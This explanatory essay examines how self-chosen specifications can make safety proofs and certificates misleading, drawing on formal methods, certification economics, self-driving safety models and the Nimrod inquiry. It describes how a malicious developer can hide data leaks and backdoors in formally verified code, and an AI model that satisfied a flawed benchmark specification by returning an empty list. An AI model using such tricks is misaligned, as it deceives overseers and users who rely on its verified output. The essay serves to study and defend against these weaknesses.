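# Who chooses the specification when a developer proves its own system safe

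## What a safety proof shows and how its specification can be weakened

Developers of safety-critical or security-critical computer systems often support their claims of safety or security with a proof, a certificate or a set of test results. Each of these compares the system with a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. A proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked step by step by a computer, that the system meets its specification on every input the specification covers, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A certificate records an evaluator's judgement that the product meets some standard. Very often, the developer making the safety claim also writes the specification. A developer who gains from a good result can choose a specification that sounds reassuring but is easy to meet, and the proof may still be correct.

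### The form of a safety claim

A full safety claim has the form "system S satisfies property P, under assumptions A, within scope B". P is the content of the specification. A is the set of conditions that the proof assumes, such as that the processor works as its manual describes. B is the part of the product that the proof, evaluation or audit examines. A security claim also needs a threat model, which lists the attackers that the claim covers, with their abilities and goals. In advertising and conversation, people shorten all this to "S is proven safe".

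The developers of seL4 publish all four parts. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may touch which memory. S is the kernel's binary code. According to *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the work, P is that this code implements the behaviour in an abstract specification and nothing more, and that the kernel enforces integrity (nobody changes data without permission) and confidentiality (nobody reads data without permission). The assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code in the ARM version are correct, that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that any device that can write to memory without going through the processor behaves well. As for B, the proof starts once the kernel has loaded correctly, which leaves out about 1,200 lines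 of start-up code. The seL4 project also warns that not every property is available on every platform and configuration. The developers openly state that the confidentiality result excludes timing channels, in which an observer infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

A proof checker tests whether P follows from A. It confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines or from the assumptions, and rejects the whole proof if any line does not. This is very useful because people make mistakes in long proofs and miss them on rereading. But a formal proof establishes "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as Trustworthy Systems puts it. The checker takes both A and P as inputs and does not compare P with what the people who depend on the system care about.

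The Lean Language Reference is the manual for Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* also separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and leaves the meaning to human readers. For proofs from someone who may be hostile, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted party writes the theorem statements in a "challenge" file, and the other party submits the proofs in a second file. Comparator confirms that both files contain exactly the same statements and runs the proofs through several independently written checkers. Part of the remedy for an untrusted prover is therefore to have a trusted party choose P. The manual still lists human error or misleading presentation in the challenge file among the remaining risks.

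Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a system in which AI agents, none trusted by default, write all the code and proofs. A human still reviews every specification, because nobody can prove that a specification is adequate. For example, one of Philipp's own specifications, for a program that checks proofs produced by other software, requires only that the program never accept a wrong proof. A version that rejected correct proofs on a hidden trigger, or that copied its input to a secret output channel, would still satisfy the theorem. Philipp did not build either backdoor, but argues from the wording of the theorem and from what each automatic check covers.

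### Who makes the claim and who relies on it

The relying party is anyone who acts on a safety claim, such as a user, buyer, regulator or court. It usually knows far less about the system than the developer does. In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria illustrate the consequence with George Akerlof's market for used cars. A town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Owners of good cars will not sell at the average price of $1,500, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. Certification exists mostly to correct this kind of failure, but it works only if the certificate measures something the buyer needs. Anderson and Fuloria complain that evaluators too often test what the vendor wants tested.

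The developer wants to ship on time at an acceptable cost, and a certificate helps sales regardless of what it measures. The relying party wants to avoid harm and may not have chosen the product. Anderson and Fuloria describe banks that cited the certified security of chip-and-PIN cards when they passed fraud losses on to customers. The banks reasoned that if someone had used the PIN, the cardholder must have been negligent or complicit. Attackers have no stake in the specification and will exploit any weakness it omits.

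*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building the most capable AI systems have a structural conflict of interest, because they profit from releasing a system and also decide whether it is too risky to release. Their safety teams may be pressured to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. This is an argument about incentives, and it does not measure how often safety teams give in to such pressure.

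A specification can be weak without being dishonest. Its author may have tried to state the right property and failed, chosen what was cheap to prove or test without looking hard at the rest (commercial convenience), or chosen a weak property to mislead others. The text can be identical in all three cases, so establishing the motive requires other evidence. Financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud, and Brundage and colleagues include that practice among the tools AI auditing should borrow. The distinction also affects the remedy, because a careful second reader catches many errors but may miss deception designed to get past review.

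The Lean Language Reference classifies proofs similarly. An "honest" attempt is meant to be a valid proof, though it may contain mistakes, while "malicious" code is written to mislead. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class as advice about how strictly to check them, not as a claim about what an AI system intended.

### Contradictory assumptions and empty conditions

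A developer can make a specification easy to meet in at least six ways. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) gives several of the clearest examples. It describes a hypothetical malicious developer whose aim is "to trap a system while delivering a mechanically checked proof of compliance". The examples use Coq, a proof assistant, and B, a method in which the developer writes an abstract specification and then an implementation, and software generates the statements that must be proved to show that the two match. These thought experiments show that such a deception would pass the checks, but not whether anyone has tried it.

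The crudest method is to assume a contradiction, because any statement can be proved from one. Suppose the assumptions include both Q and not-Q. Since Q is true, the statement "Q is true or the system is safe" is also true. But not-Q means that Q is false, so the system must be safe. The same steps can also prove that the system is unsafe.

Jaeger and Hardin write a B specification with a variable that must equal both 0 and 1, add "0 = 1" as a claim to prove, and note that most B tools will report the result as 100 percent proven. Their other example, which is harder to spot, posits a function from natural numbers to natural numbers whose value drops every time its input grows. No such function exists, because its values would eventually have to fall below zero. The tools do not check for such contradictions, partly because no algorithm can find them all. B relies on the fact that nobody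 can implement a contradictory specification, so the flaw must surface once somebody tries. But some levels of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, require a formal statement of the security policy but not a formal implementation, so the contradiction can survive certification.

A specification can also be weakened by accident. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a project that uses AI to translate known mathematics into a formal language. One theorem, about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, passed a check that translated the formal version back into ordinary mathematics and compared it with the original. A later review of the proof found that two of its assumptions, that the list of zeros was complete and that it came in a certain order, could not both hold as written. This appears to have been an honest mistake.

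Even a consistent specification can be satisfied vacuously, meaning that a system meets it only because the situation it describes never arises. The standard example, which appears in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), is the requirement that an acknowledgment follow every request. A system that never issues a request meets this requirement. The checker is correct to accept the system because, in logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, but the result does not show that the acknowledgments work. Similarly, a machine that must stop whenever its sensor detects a person satisfies that rule if the sensor is unplugged.

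The specification of a single program has a precondition (what must hold before it runs) and a postcondition (what must hold when it finishes). *VerusEval* (2026) points out that if the precondition can never be true, or the postcondition can never be false, every program meets the specification. Jaeger and Hardin recall a similar, well-known example from a textbook on B, a database of individuals in which every new entry must have a father and a mother on record. The database starts empty, so no one can ever be added.

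### Cases that the specification leaves open

Jaeger and Hardin's next example is a function that returns the first element of a list of numbers. Its specification requires the result to be the first element whenever the list is not empty. The malicious developer's program meets this requirement, but for an empty list it returns a secret, such as part of a stored key. The proof still succeeds because the specification requires only that the result for an empty list be a natural number, which the secret is.

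A stricter version of the specification requires callers to supply a proof that the list is not empty. This works inside Coq, since nobody can prove that an empty list has elements. But Coq removes all proofs when it turns a verified development into a running program, because a computer can't execute them. The resulting program can be the same as before, including the secret, and nothing outside Coq prevents a caller from giving it an empty list. Adding "if the list is empty, return 0" to the specification blocks the leak, because the specification then covers every case.

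The same gap can hide a leak of confidential data. Jaeger and Hardin specify an operation that reads a file, with the precondition that the file exists. When someone requests a file that does not exist, their malicious version creates one, stores a confidential value in it and makes it readable only by a user the developer has invented. It also leaves the new file out of the system's file count. This satisfies the specification because, in B, the caller is responsible for meeting the precondition, and the specification guarantees nothing if the caller does not. If the specification had used a test instead ("if the file exists, return its contents; otherwise do nothing"), creating the extra file would have violated it. Jaeger and Hardin recommend this defensive style for secure systems, though it adds some redundant checks.

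### Properties that leave out the harm

A specification can cover every case and still fail to forbid what people fear. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a set of problems in which AI models write programs together with proofs, contains a small example. One specification was meant to describe a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, but it evidently contained a mistake. It required the result to be in order, and it required that a number be in the result exactly when the number is in the original list and occurs once in the result. An AI model answered with a program that always returns the empty list. No number is in an empty list or occurs once in it, so both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every number, and the condition holds. The specification should have required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the original list, and separately that no number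 occur twice in the result.

In the extreme case, the specification leaves the property out. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method for having an AI model write verified code, and checked the results with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On one standard set of programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the samples, but 94.7 percent of those contained no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved properties such as termination but nothing general about the programs' answers. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single "verified" percentage, and say explicitly that the other team's method is not defective.

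A property can require much less than its name suggests. In one example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition, labelled as the correctness of the maximum, requires only that the result not be negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, which satisfies the postcondition even though the correct answer is 7.

Jaeger and Hardin's airlock example is subtler because its specification appears to rule out the exact harm. The specification includes an invariant (a condition the system must preserve) that the airlock's two doors are never both open. The operation that opens door 1 may act only if door 2 is locked. In the malicious version, that operation opens door 1 and then tests a hidden condition. If the condition holds, it also opens door 2, waits, and locks door 2 again before finishing, so both doors are open during the wait.

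The proof succeeds because B checks the system's state only before and after each operation. After the operation, door 1 is open and door 2 is locked, as the specification requires. Formal methods normally ignore what happens in between, which is sensible for most purposes. The order in which a sorting program moves its numbers, for example, doesn't matter. The hidden condition keeps the behaviour from showing up in tests. A requirement that at most one door be open at every instant, including during an operation, would have blocked the trick, but a customer who reads "invariant" as "always true" would not think to ask for it. An ordinary B invariant cannot express this requirement, and Jaeger and Hardin refer developers who need it to special modelling choices or dedicated techniques.

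An operation can meet its specification and still leak confidential information. For example, a login system stores a password for each account and offers an operation that lists the accounts. The specification requires the list to contain each account exactly once but does not fix the order. A malicious developer adds a number called *guess*, which the developer can change from outside, and programs the operation to return the accounts in ascending order if the administrator's password, read as a number, is smaller than *guess*, and in descending order otherwise. Each call therefore reveals whether the password is smaller than *guess*. By halving the range of possible passwords each time, the developer can find one password among a million in 20 calls.

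Both orders are correct lists of the accounts, so the proof succeeds. Jaeger and Hardin consider two repairs. The first is to require ascending order in the specification, which closes this channel. They think this is impractical as a general policy, because it means removing all freedom from every operation, and most specification languages cannot even express that requirement. The second is to require that the list depend only on the set of accounts. This states the real concern much better and stops the developer from leaking information through the order, but it constrains only the result. The developer can still make the operation pause for a time that depends on the password, and an observer with a clock learns the same bit. Confidentiality is a limit on how a program arrives at its answer, and the specifications in these methods describe what the answer is, so Jaeger and Hardin advise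 adding other kinds of analysis that trace which data influence which behaviour.

### Narrow scope, missing attackers and late pass marks

The remaining ways of weakening a claim apply to tests and certificates as well as proofs. One is to restrict the claim's scope. The IBM 4758, a device for storing cryptographic keys, was the first product to reach the highest level of FIPS-140, a US government scheme for such equipment. Certification at that level is a claim that no known technique, from drilling to measuring power use, can extract the keys. The certificate covered only the hardware. Anderson and Fuloria report that Anderson's group attacked the device's software instead and found flaws that exposed key material. Most of IBM's customers had not known that the certificate excluded the software, and by Anderson and Fuloria's account, IBM did little to tell them. The scope seems to have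 been chosen for convenience, since certifying the device as delivered, with its software, would have meant dealing with the flaws.

The threat model can also omit the attack that burglars actually use. American standards for high-security locks required a lock to resist picking for a set time. They did not mention bumping, in which the attacker inserts a cut-down key, applies a turning force and taps the key with a soft hammer so that the pins jump clear. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to bump. Anderson and Fuloria write that the vendors had in effect written the standards, and had tested against threats they could handle fairly easily. The wording of the standards does not show whether the vendors knew about bumping at the time. A requirement to resist covert opening by any known technique for the same period would have caught the problem, but it would have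 cost more to test and aged less well.

Finally, a developer can choose the test or the pass mark after seeing the results. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests by luck. A developer who commits to one test in advance has a 5 percent chance of a false pass. A developer who runs all 20 and then publishes a success has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding one to publish. Similarly, if a model refuses 91 of 100 dangerous requests, a developer who has already seen the figure can announce that 90 counts as safe. In both cases, every published statement may be true. Fixing the tests, scoring and pass mark beforehand and reporting every run prevents this, but outsiders can seldom confirm that a developer has done so. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information about frontier AI systems rarely shows whether a company has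 softened or withheld negative findings.

### Who should write the specification

People disagree about who should write the specification. Some think the developer should, because it knows the system best. Others prefer an outside body that gains nothing from a good result. A third group would let attackers choose the test, because they expect attackers to look where the developer did not. A fourth group doubts that anyone can write an adequate specification, since they think no written property fully captures safety.

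## The case for letting the developer write the specification

A developer that builds a system learns how it can fail. Its engineers know which parts they never tested together, which faults came back after they thought they had fixed them, and which assumptions they argued about. They write little of this down, so an outsider who drafts the specification must ask them or work without that knowledge.

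A new technology may also have no standard for an outsider to apply. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, reported that no standard existed for judging whether a self-driving car makes safe decisions. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. The car industry did have ISO 26262, which covers hardware failures and software bugs, but a car free of both can still decide to pull out in front of a lorry. So Mobileye wrote its own specification. Frontier AI companies, which write their own safety frameworks, are in a similar position.

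Even where rules exist, they can encourage box-ticking. A company can install everything the rules require and pass every test, yet still miss a hazard specific to its own system, and once it has complied it has little reason to keep looking. If the company must instead explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are enough, it has to look for hazards itself and cannot later blame the rules.

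### Safety cases

The most developed form of this idea is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The company that builds or runs the system writes the argument. A regulator then challenges it and can accept it, reject it or ask for more evidence.

Britain's offshore oil industry moved to safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended replacing many of the detailed instructions in regulations with goals, and requiring each operator to show the regulator how it would meet them. Platforms differ too much for one list of rules to cover the hazards of each, and a list leaves finding the hazards to whoever wrote it. The nuclear and rail industries use safety cases too. The British armed forces adopted them in 2002, according to *The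 folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the manufacturer must demonstrate that it poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The draft set general requirements, such as that the system must not cause a collision by its driving, but no numerical performance requirements. The manufacturer describes the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which it designed the system, and these become assumptions of its safety case. Authorities may demand demonstrations,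 audits or further tests.

Sidley contrasts this with US federal vehicle standards, which by law must be specific and objective. The government writes those standards, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. With a safety case, the manufacturer writes most of the specification and an outsider judges whether it is good enough. Neither arrangement leaves both the writing and the judging to the company, and defenders of developer-written specifications can reasonably say they never asked for that.

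### Buyers who treat silence as bad news

Buyers might challenge the developer where no regulator does. The economic argument for this is known as unraveling, which *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) traces to several papers, including Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $100, $200, $300 or $400 to a buyer, and the seller can prove its true value at no cost. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, $250, so sellers of $300 and $400 products would publish their proofs. Buyers would then infer that a silent seller's product was worth $100 or $200 and offer only $150, so the $200 seller would publish as well. Only the $100 seller would have no reason to publish, and buyers would know that any silent seller's product was worth $100.

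If a developer proves that its system keeps data intact but makes no claim about secrecy, sceptical buyers will assume that the system leaks data. The developer then gains nothing from a narrow specification and has a reason to publish the strongest one it can meet. On this argument, it does not matter that the developer chose the specification, because buyers assume the worst about whatever it left out.

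The argument depends on several conditions, the first of which is that proof costs little. If publishing costs $60 in the example, the $200 seller would make $140 by publishing and $150 by not publishing, so the sellers of the two worst products would publish nothing. Formal verification is expensive, so a developer without a proof may have a safe system but too little money to prove it.

Sellers must also know their own quality, and buyers must know that they know. Suppose that half of all sellers have no evidence about their products. Buyers can't tell these sellers from the ones who are hiding something, so a silent seller's product is worth about $217 on average, and the $200 seller does better by staying silent. Finally, sellers must be unable to fake a proof, and buyers must notice what a seller leaves out. Most customers for IBM's key-storage device, described earlier, did not know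 that its certificate excluded the software, so they could not treat the omission as a warning.

Asseyer and Weksler show that a certifier may have its own reasons to stop the unraveling. In their model, a seller does not know its product's quality until it buys a certificate, and buyers can't see whether it bought one. Sellers will pay more for a certificate if they can hide a bad result and look like a seller that never applied. A profit-maximising certifier therefore sets a fee at which only some sellers apply, so buyers can't tell whether a seller that publishes nothing got a bad result or never applied. A regulator who wanted buyers to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise certificate, because more sellers would then buy it and publish the result. The model assumes that certification costs something and that better products are worth more to the seller too.

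Asseyer and Weksler point out that credit ratings have around 20 grades and cover only about half of US municipal bonds, while the Energy Star label has about three grades and covers 96 percent of the American dishwasher market. The comparison fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways.

### Choosing a friendly certifier

A developer that does not certify itself can often choose who will. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, model this choice as a game. First, the developer chooses among certifiers that range from those who care mostly about users to those who care a good deal about the developer's profit. Next, the certifier examines the product and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding concessions such as a lower price. Users then decide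 whether to adopt the product. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement is more persuasive.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a compact version of the model, in which a product's value to users is the sum of its known appeal, its hidden quality and any concessions. Suppose there are no concessions, and hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10. If products have a known appeal of −2, users will trust an endorsement only if the endorsed products have an average hidden quality of at least 2. A certifier can meet that requirement by rejecting products with hidden quality below −6, which means it endorses 80 percent of them. If the known appeal is −6, the certifier must reject products with hidden quality below 2, and it endorses only 40 percent.

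A certifier that cared only about users would set its cut-offs at 2 and 6. The developer of the more appealing product can therefore use a certifier 8 points more lenient than users would like, while the other developer can use one only 4 points more lenient. This is why more appealing products get more lenient certifiers. Their developers also need to make fewer concessions, because users are already close to adopting the products.

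The developer has to persuade users, which limits how lenient a certifier it can choose. Lerner and Tirole provide the most useful result in the literature for someone who wants developers to choose their own examiners. They find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a product is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when the product is attractive.

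This argument, however, depends on users knowing how much each certifier favors the developer and bearing the consequences of their decisions. In the numerical example, half of the endorsed products leave their users worse off, and users break even only on average. That may be acceptable for a video format, but it is much less acceptable for a machine that can injure people who never chose to use it.

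Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 standard-setting organisations. As the model predicts, organisations that favoured the companies proposing a technology demanded fewer concessions from them. Also as predicted, these organisations were more common in mature fields, where the researchers expected proposals to be more attractive. The concessions in the data concern patent licensing, so the study supports the theory of how companies choose among certifiers but does not show that the resulting standards are safe.

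In a different model, developers of new technology have more reason to seek tough tests. Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, let the firm set its price after the test result comes out, and find that it always chooses either the toughest test available or the softest. It chooses the toughest when buyers start out doubtful and have little information of their own, as with an innovative product, because passing then lets it charge a much higher price. It prefers the softest when the product is familiar.

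### When inaccurate certificates pay

This suggests that a developer with a good product will want an accurate certificate. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, ask whether this holds when two sellers compete. In their model, the certifier reports the true quality with some probability and otherwise reports a quality drawn at random. A seller makes money only if buyers think its product is better than its rival's. Errors make good and bad products harder to tell apart, which lowers profits. But they can also make two equally good products look different, which raises profits, because sellers of identical products would compete their prices down to nothing.

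In one of Shapiro and Vu's examples, a product is worth 3 with probability two-thirds and 1 otherwise, and only sellers of good products apply for certificates. With perfect certification, a seller has a 22 percent chance of having a good, certified product while its rival has no certificate. It can then charge 2 more than its rival, so its expected profit is about 0.44 before fees. If the certifier is accurate only half the time, that chance rises to about 25 percent, but an uncertified product might now be a good one that was denied a certificate. Buyers who care only about averages value it at 1.5, so the certified seller can charge only 1.5 more, and its expected profit falls to 0.37. Shapiro and Vu prove that accurate certification is always more profitable with such buyers.

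The result can reverse if buyers are loss-averse, meaning they mind a disappointment more than they enjoy an equal gain. The uncertified product is now a gamble, and loss-averse buyers in the example value it at only about 1.13. The certified seller keeps a price advantage of nearly 1.9, and its expected profit rises to 0.46, slightly more than with perfect certification.

Shapiro and Vu also ran an experiment with 152 students in Vietnam, who traded in groups of two sellers and two buyers. When quality ranged from 50 to 100, sellers earned an average of 42.61 with accurate certificates and 44.83 with noisy ones. When it ranged only from 80 to 100, so that the products were more alike, they earned 45.82 and 64.06. Buyers earned more with accurate certificates. Part of the sellers' difference came from fees, because they bought accurate certificates more often, but in the narrower range they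 earned more with noisy certificates even before fees. The experiment did not vary loss aversion, so it can't show that loss aversion caused the difference, and Shapiro and Vu think that disagreement among buyers about quality also played a part.

The students did treat silence as bad news in the wider range. When neither seller disclosed a certificate, they bought less often than students in a market with no certification. In the narrower range, where even the worst product was fairly good, they still bought more than 90 percent of the time. The scepticism that the unraveling argument relies on therefore appeared only where buyers could lose a lot on a bad purchase. People who buy safety-critical systems have a lot to lose, which should make them sceptical, but it may also make them loss-averse, and sellers can profit from loss-averse buyers by using vague certificates.

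### Mobileye's specification for safe driving

These models reduce quality to a single number, but a developer writing a real specification makes many separate choices. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote Mobileye's specification, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), because they thought road testing could not establish whether a car was safe. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. To show that a car was a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

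A proof that the car will never be in a collision is also out of reach. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. RSS therefore aims to prove that the car never causes a collision, and the model itself defines what counts as causing one. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
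- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose the rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed u. The front car brakes suddenly, at a rate of at most f. The rear car takes a time t to respond, during which it may even accelerate, at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least r. The smallest safe distance is

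d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2r) − u²/(2f)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then respond properly, which means braking at r or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof starts from a moment when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, there is no collision. If it becomes dangerous, it is d at that moment, which by the formula is enough room for the worst permitted case. The rear car therefore reaches a safe gap or stops without hitting anything, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment.

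Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². If the developer promises that the rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or more, and assumes that the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is 31.5 + 136.1 − 56.3, or about 111 metres. If both figures are 6 m/s², it is 31.5 + 90.8 − 75, or about 47 metres. The theorem is true in both cases. (The published proof covers only the case where r is smaller than f, but the argument also works when they are equal.) Part of the reduction comes from promising better brakes, which engineers can check on a test track. The rest comes from assuming that other drivers brake more gently, which the developer can't control.

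If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car, only 47 metres behind, uses its full response time before braking at 6 m/s², the rear car will hit it at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The theorem still holds, because it covers only front cars that brake at 6 m/s² or less. The rear car has also responded properly, as RSS defines it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain this trade-off openly, and nothing in their paper suggests an attempt to mislead. A higher value for f makes the assumption safer but the driving more timid, and with no limit on f the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. With r at 4, that means a gap of about 168 metres. They argue that regulation should set these values because they determine what every driver may assume about the others. Mobileye had a commercial interest in figures that let its cars keep up with traffic, but the public also wants traffic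 to move.

Outsiders have since checked parts of the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously, and proves that there are no collisions along the direction of travel. Such a check cannot establish which values are right. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, argues that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

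The IEEE, a professional association of engineers that publishes technical standards, then took up the question of assumptions. Its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that safety models for automated driving must consider. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the working group for more than two years, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over as acting chair in 2022, according to a status report by IEEE (2022). According to IEEE's working group page (*WG*), the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to determine values for the assumptions.

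The standard remains in force, and an amendment of May 2026 adds more scenarios and types of road user. IEEE's latest status report (2026) lists eight voting companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye is not among them, and regulators attend only occasionally, as observers. The specification has therefore moved from one developer to a committee of developers and their suppliers. That makes it harder for any one company to pick convenient assumptions, but the members share an interest in assumptions they can all meet. The draft UN regulation also did not set the numbers that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set.

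### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had been judged safe in a safety case completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, became the best-known criticism of safety cases.

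Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, says the Ministry of Defence handed the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft to the manufacturer, which took four years over it. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base took part, and few people there knew the document existed. The manufacturer had not properly closed or mitigated 40 percent of the risks, including the one that destroyed a Nimrod. The parties signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation.

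The deeper fault was that the people preparing the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was safe when they should have tested whether it was. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a passage from the Review that attributes this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They set about documenting its safety, and nobody searched hard for reasons to doubt it. Haddon-Cave found the same habit in military safety cases generally, and complained that they tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted. They had also become the box-ticking exercises that safety cases were supposed to replace.

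The Review attributed the failure to "incompetence, complacency and cynicism", so it did not regard all of it as honest error. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, disputed part of the account. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the company's reply that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined".

Defenders of safety cases reply that independent challenge is part of the method, and that the Nimrod case never received it. Haddon-Cave largely agrees, calling safety cases "invaluable" and recommending that they be kept. He also cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who wrote that a safety case needs one person skilled at developing it and another skilled at challenging its assumptions, and that the second person is too often missing.

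But the Nimrod case did have an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, and the inquiry blamed it as well, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. A witness at an earlier inquiry, into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had described how such a check can fail, with auditors following paper trails to check that a company was complying with its safety case but seldom asking whether the safety case itself was adequate. The reply therefore works only if the challenger examines the assumptions and has the power to reject them.

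Nimrod also complicates the claim that the developer knows best. The manufacturer knew the design, but the crews and engineers knew how an ageing aircraft behaved in service, and they had the strongest personal interest in its safety. Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed services and their regulator write safety cases themselves, with a major role for front-line staff, instead of outsourcing them to industry. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In December 2009, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave welcomed this in his *Nimrod Review* statement (2009), singling out a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

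## The case for a specification written by an outside body

Nobody challenged the Nimrod safety case hard enough. But even a regulator who fully understands a test and sees every result may gain nothing from it if the developer designed it. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved this in 2011, and their result is the main theoretical reason for having an outside body write the specification.

### An honest test that favours the developer

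*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant and must report whatever the investigation finds to a judge. The same numbers work for a developer and a regulator. Suppose that 30 percent of systems are safe, that neither side knows whether the developer's system is one of them, and that the regulator approves any system that is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. The regulator would approve no systems without a test, and the 30 percent that are safe with a perfect test.

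The developer can do better with a test that passes every safe system and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, the 30 safe ones pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A system that passes is therefore exactly 50 percent likely to be safe, and the regulator approves it. The developer wins approval 60 percent of the time, and half of the approved systems are unsafe.

A specification can look ordinary and still let unsafe systems pass. Suppose that every unsafe system has exactly one of seven equally common faults. If a developer writes a specification that rules out four of the faults and does not mention the other three, three in seven unsafe systems could still meet it.

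The regulator gets no benefit from the developer's test. If it rejected every system, it would be right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the test, the regulator correctly approves 30 safe systems and correctly rejects 40 unsafe ones, so it is still right about 70. A perfect test would make it right about all 100.

In the model, the developer cannot conceal or distort what the test finds, and the regulator knows both how the test works and why the developer chose it. A rule that every run must be reported would stop a developer from running 20 tests and publishing only the one success, but it would change nothing in the model, where the developer already reports every run. Treating silence as bad news would not help either, because the regulator has already allowed for what the test leaves out.

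A stricter regulator gets a better test. If it requires 90 percent confidence that a system is safe, the developer can let through only about one unsafe system in 21, and wins approval a third of the time. But the developer still lets through as many unsafe systems as the regulator will tolerate. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the developer benefits from designing the test whenever the regulator would refuse approval without evidence and a little evidence would not change its mind. Most regulators of dangerous products fit this description.

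The obvious remedy is for the regulator to design the test, but this is harder in practice than in the model, where anyone can design any test without spending resources. A real outside body may know too little to write a good one.

### From the Responsible Authority to paid laboratories

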